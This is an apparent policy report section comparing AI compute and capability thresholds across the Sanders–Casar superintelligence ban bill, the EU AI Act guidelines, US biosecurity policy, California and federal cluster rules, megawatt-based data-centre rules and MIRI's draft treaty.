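Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute figure. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. One of these is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

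Read broadly, this would cover far more biological tools than the order did, and would ban them instead of requiring a report. A small protein design model could fall under it regardless of its compute or training data. However, the bill describes a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A model that only designs proteins seems unlikely to do that, so its developer could reasonably argue that it was exempt. Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he probably did not intend the broad reading.

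A capability test can cover the small models that a compute trigger misses. But a developer might discover a banned capability only after training the model, and would by then have broken the law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by a critic of the bill, points out that the criminal penalties, which carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. It also argues that today's leading models already have some of the banned traits by the sponsors' own account, since Sanders and Casar have said current models can hack into computers and automate AI research.

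### The European Commission's 10^23

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act also use a threshold of 10^23 operations, but to identify general-purpose models rather than biological ones. The Act puts basic duties, such as documentation, on developers of general-purpose models. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

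The Commission reached this number by way of model size. A recital in the Act, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The Commission took 10^23 operations as roughly the compute such a model needs. By the usual rule, a billion parameters would reach that level with about 17 trillion tokens:

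6 × 1 billion parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 10^23 operations

In a consultation three months before the final guidelines, the Commission had proposed 10^22, which would not have matched the figure in Biden's order.

A narrow protein model fails the second half of the test. ESM3 used about ten times the Commission's compute threshold, but it produces descriptions of proteins, not language, images or video. Even if protein sequences counted as language, such a model would fall short because the Act requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. It is not general-purpose because it does just one job, even though it works with human language and is well above the threshold. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific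 research.

Galactica was probably outside the order's biological trigger, but it would meet the Commission's test because its training used more than 10^23 operations and it generates text.

Biological sequences appear elsewhere in the AI Act. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, so their developers have extra duties. The Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex. One criterion is the type of data the model takes in and produces, and the annex gives "biological sequences" as its example.

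This could cover models the order missed, such as a large chatbot whose developer added every known protein sequence to a mostly English training set. It could not cover models like ESM3 or Evo 2, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Commission is not known to have designated any model on this ground.

### American biosecurity policy since 2025

Since the revocation, the federal government has concentrated on laboratories, DNA suppliers and finished general models instead of the training of biological ones.

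Trump's May 2025 order on biological research restricted federal funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. It also gave officials 90 days to revise the rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but they missed the deadline. The research policy that Trump told them to replace had encouraged, but not required, institutions to oversee computational models of any size that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

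The administration's July 2025 AI plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, returned to DNA screening. It called for requiring all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Otherwise, a customer might split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order each from a different company. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that NIST appoint an outside body to run a database of suspected split orders and other attempts at concealment. Suppliers could then detect split orders without giving their customer lists to competitors.

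The plan also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, a role in testing models for national security risks, including biological risks. CAISI works with developers largely through voluntary agreements. It mainly tests general models, which companies can still change or restrict after a worrying result. Many biological tools are already freely available to download, and the plan encourages developers to release open models because they benefit start-ups and academic researchers.

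Federal texts still mention biological training data, but mostly to increase its supply. The AI plan suggested sequencing the genomes of organisms on federal land, partly to help train biological models. The *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have NIST set definitions and standards to make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI. If the National Academies are right that new capabilities in biology follow good data, these measures would speed up the development the biological trigger was meant to reveal. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the same data could help researchers develop medicines. However, neither measure creates a reporting duty for the resulting models.

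### What became of the cluster trigger

California's SB 1047 copied most of the order's definition of a cluster, including the 10^20 figure, but used it for a different purpose. The bill would have required cluster operators to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model it covered, rather than report their machines to the government. This would have addressed a weakness of the order's cluster reports, which included no information about users.

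Although SB 53 came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, it dropped the duty. He is not known to have given a specific reason. The only cluster in SB 53 is CalCompute, a public cluster that the state hopes to create for research.

Romney's federal bill also kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. It required the machines to be "physically co-located", "including those connected" by a network of over 100 gigabits per second. The word "including" suggests that machines on one site could count even without a fast network, whereas the order had made the network a condition. The owner would have had to report only its name and the site's location, not the site's computing power. The bill would also have required chip sellers and cloud companies to identify foreign customers.

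Six days before Biden left office, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) offered federal land for "frontier AI data centers". It set no numerical threshold for these sites, but defined them as ones that could be used to develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model close to or beyond the state of the art. This definition does not go out of date as models improve, which suits a programme in which officials choose sites one at a time. It would work badly for a reporting duty, because owners would have to guess how much computing power their competitors' best models needed.

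That order also defined a data centre as "one or more" structures, or a dedicated space within a structure. The same wording in Executive Order 14110 would have helped settle whether OpenAI's buildings in Arizona were one cluster or several.

### Megawatts instead of operations

Recent rules for data centres more often set thresholds by electricity use. When Trump replaced Biden's land order in July 2025, he offered faster permits to AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Sanders's bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) received on 25 March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

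Owners and officials can measure power without arguing about numerical precision, but a threshold in megawatts allows more computing as chips become more efficient. Even if all the electricity went to H100s at 700 watts each, 20 megawatts would run about 28,600 of them, with a combined capacity a little over half the order's cluster trigger at 8-bit precision. At the density Nvidia gives for its newer Rubin chips, the same power would run about 8,000, with a combined capacity 1.4 times the trigger.

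The EU already requires reports from much smaller sites. Under its energy efficiency rules, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough power for about 700 H100s, must report their energy use and related information to a European database. These rules show that a government can require reports from many small sites, although the reports were introduced to save energy and don't reveal what anyone is training.

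The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location after export. It is meant to stop chips from being smuggled to China and other restricted countries, and it would not create a register of domestic clusters.

### A threshold of 16 chips

MIRI's draft treaty would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. Owners would have to keep these clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors could check how they were used. The treaty's threshold is roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times lower than the order's cluster trigger, depending on numerical precision.

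The reason for so low a threshold is that MIRI wants to stop large training runs, not just learn about them. The draft would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. At 30% utilisation, a cluster just below the order's trigger could perform 10^24 operations in about nine hours. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need five years:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds

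The same 16 chips could still reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days and reach the order's biological trigger in six months. A higher hardware threshold would make it easier to train a banned model by linking several undeclared clusters. MIRI also argues that few private individuals would be affected, because 16 H100s cost around half a million dollars in 2025.

This is the only hardware threshold in the table that would cover the clusters biologists use. A laboratory with 64 H100s has four times the permitted number. The training limits would also affect biology more than anything in the order did, although MIRI did not design them for that. ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN each used more than 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have banned them unless the enforcing agency granted an exception. The draft allows exceptions for fields the agency considers safe, and gives medical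 technology as an example. A tool for designing medicines might qualify, but its usefulness for that purpose would not prove that it was safe.

One objection to such a treaty is that inspectors would have to find and supervise a very large number of small clusters. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and together draw about 11 kilowatts. Universities, hospitals and ordinary companies own clusters of that size, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI. The burden would also grow as chips improved. At 16-bit precision, four Rubin chips are about as fast as 16 H100s, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover a single small server.

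Existing monitoring methods work best on large sites. Ansari considers power measurements usable now for rough detection, but notes that they cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured their false alarm rate. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when users cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when users spread training across several cloud companies.

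Chips that count their own operations would make small clusters easier to supervise. H100s already have counters that could be adapted, but engineers designed these counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Other proposals also depend on such technology. For example, the "Global Compute Pause Button" combines registers of chips with licences and built-in limits on how many operations the chips can perform.

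Ansari finds Biden's order somewhat encouraging, arguing that it showed reporting by cloud companies was feasible. This overstates what the order showed, because neither the permanent reporting rule nor the rule for cloud companies ever took effect. The order is better evidence that officials could write such rules than that they could make them work.

MIRI's threshold would also need support from the governments with the most chips, especially the United States and China. Sanders and Casar want American diplomats to seek an international ban on superintelligence. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported the day Sanders and Casar released their bill.
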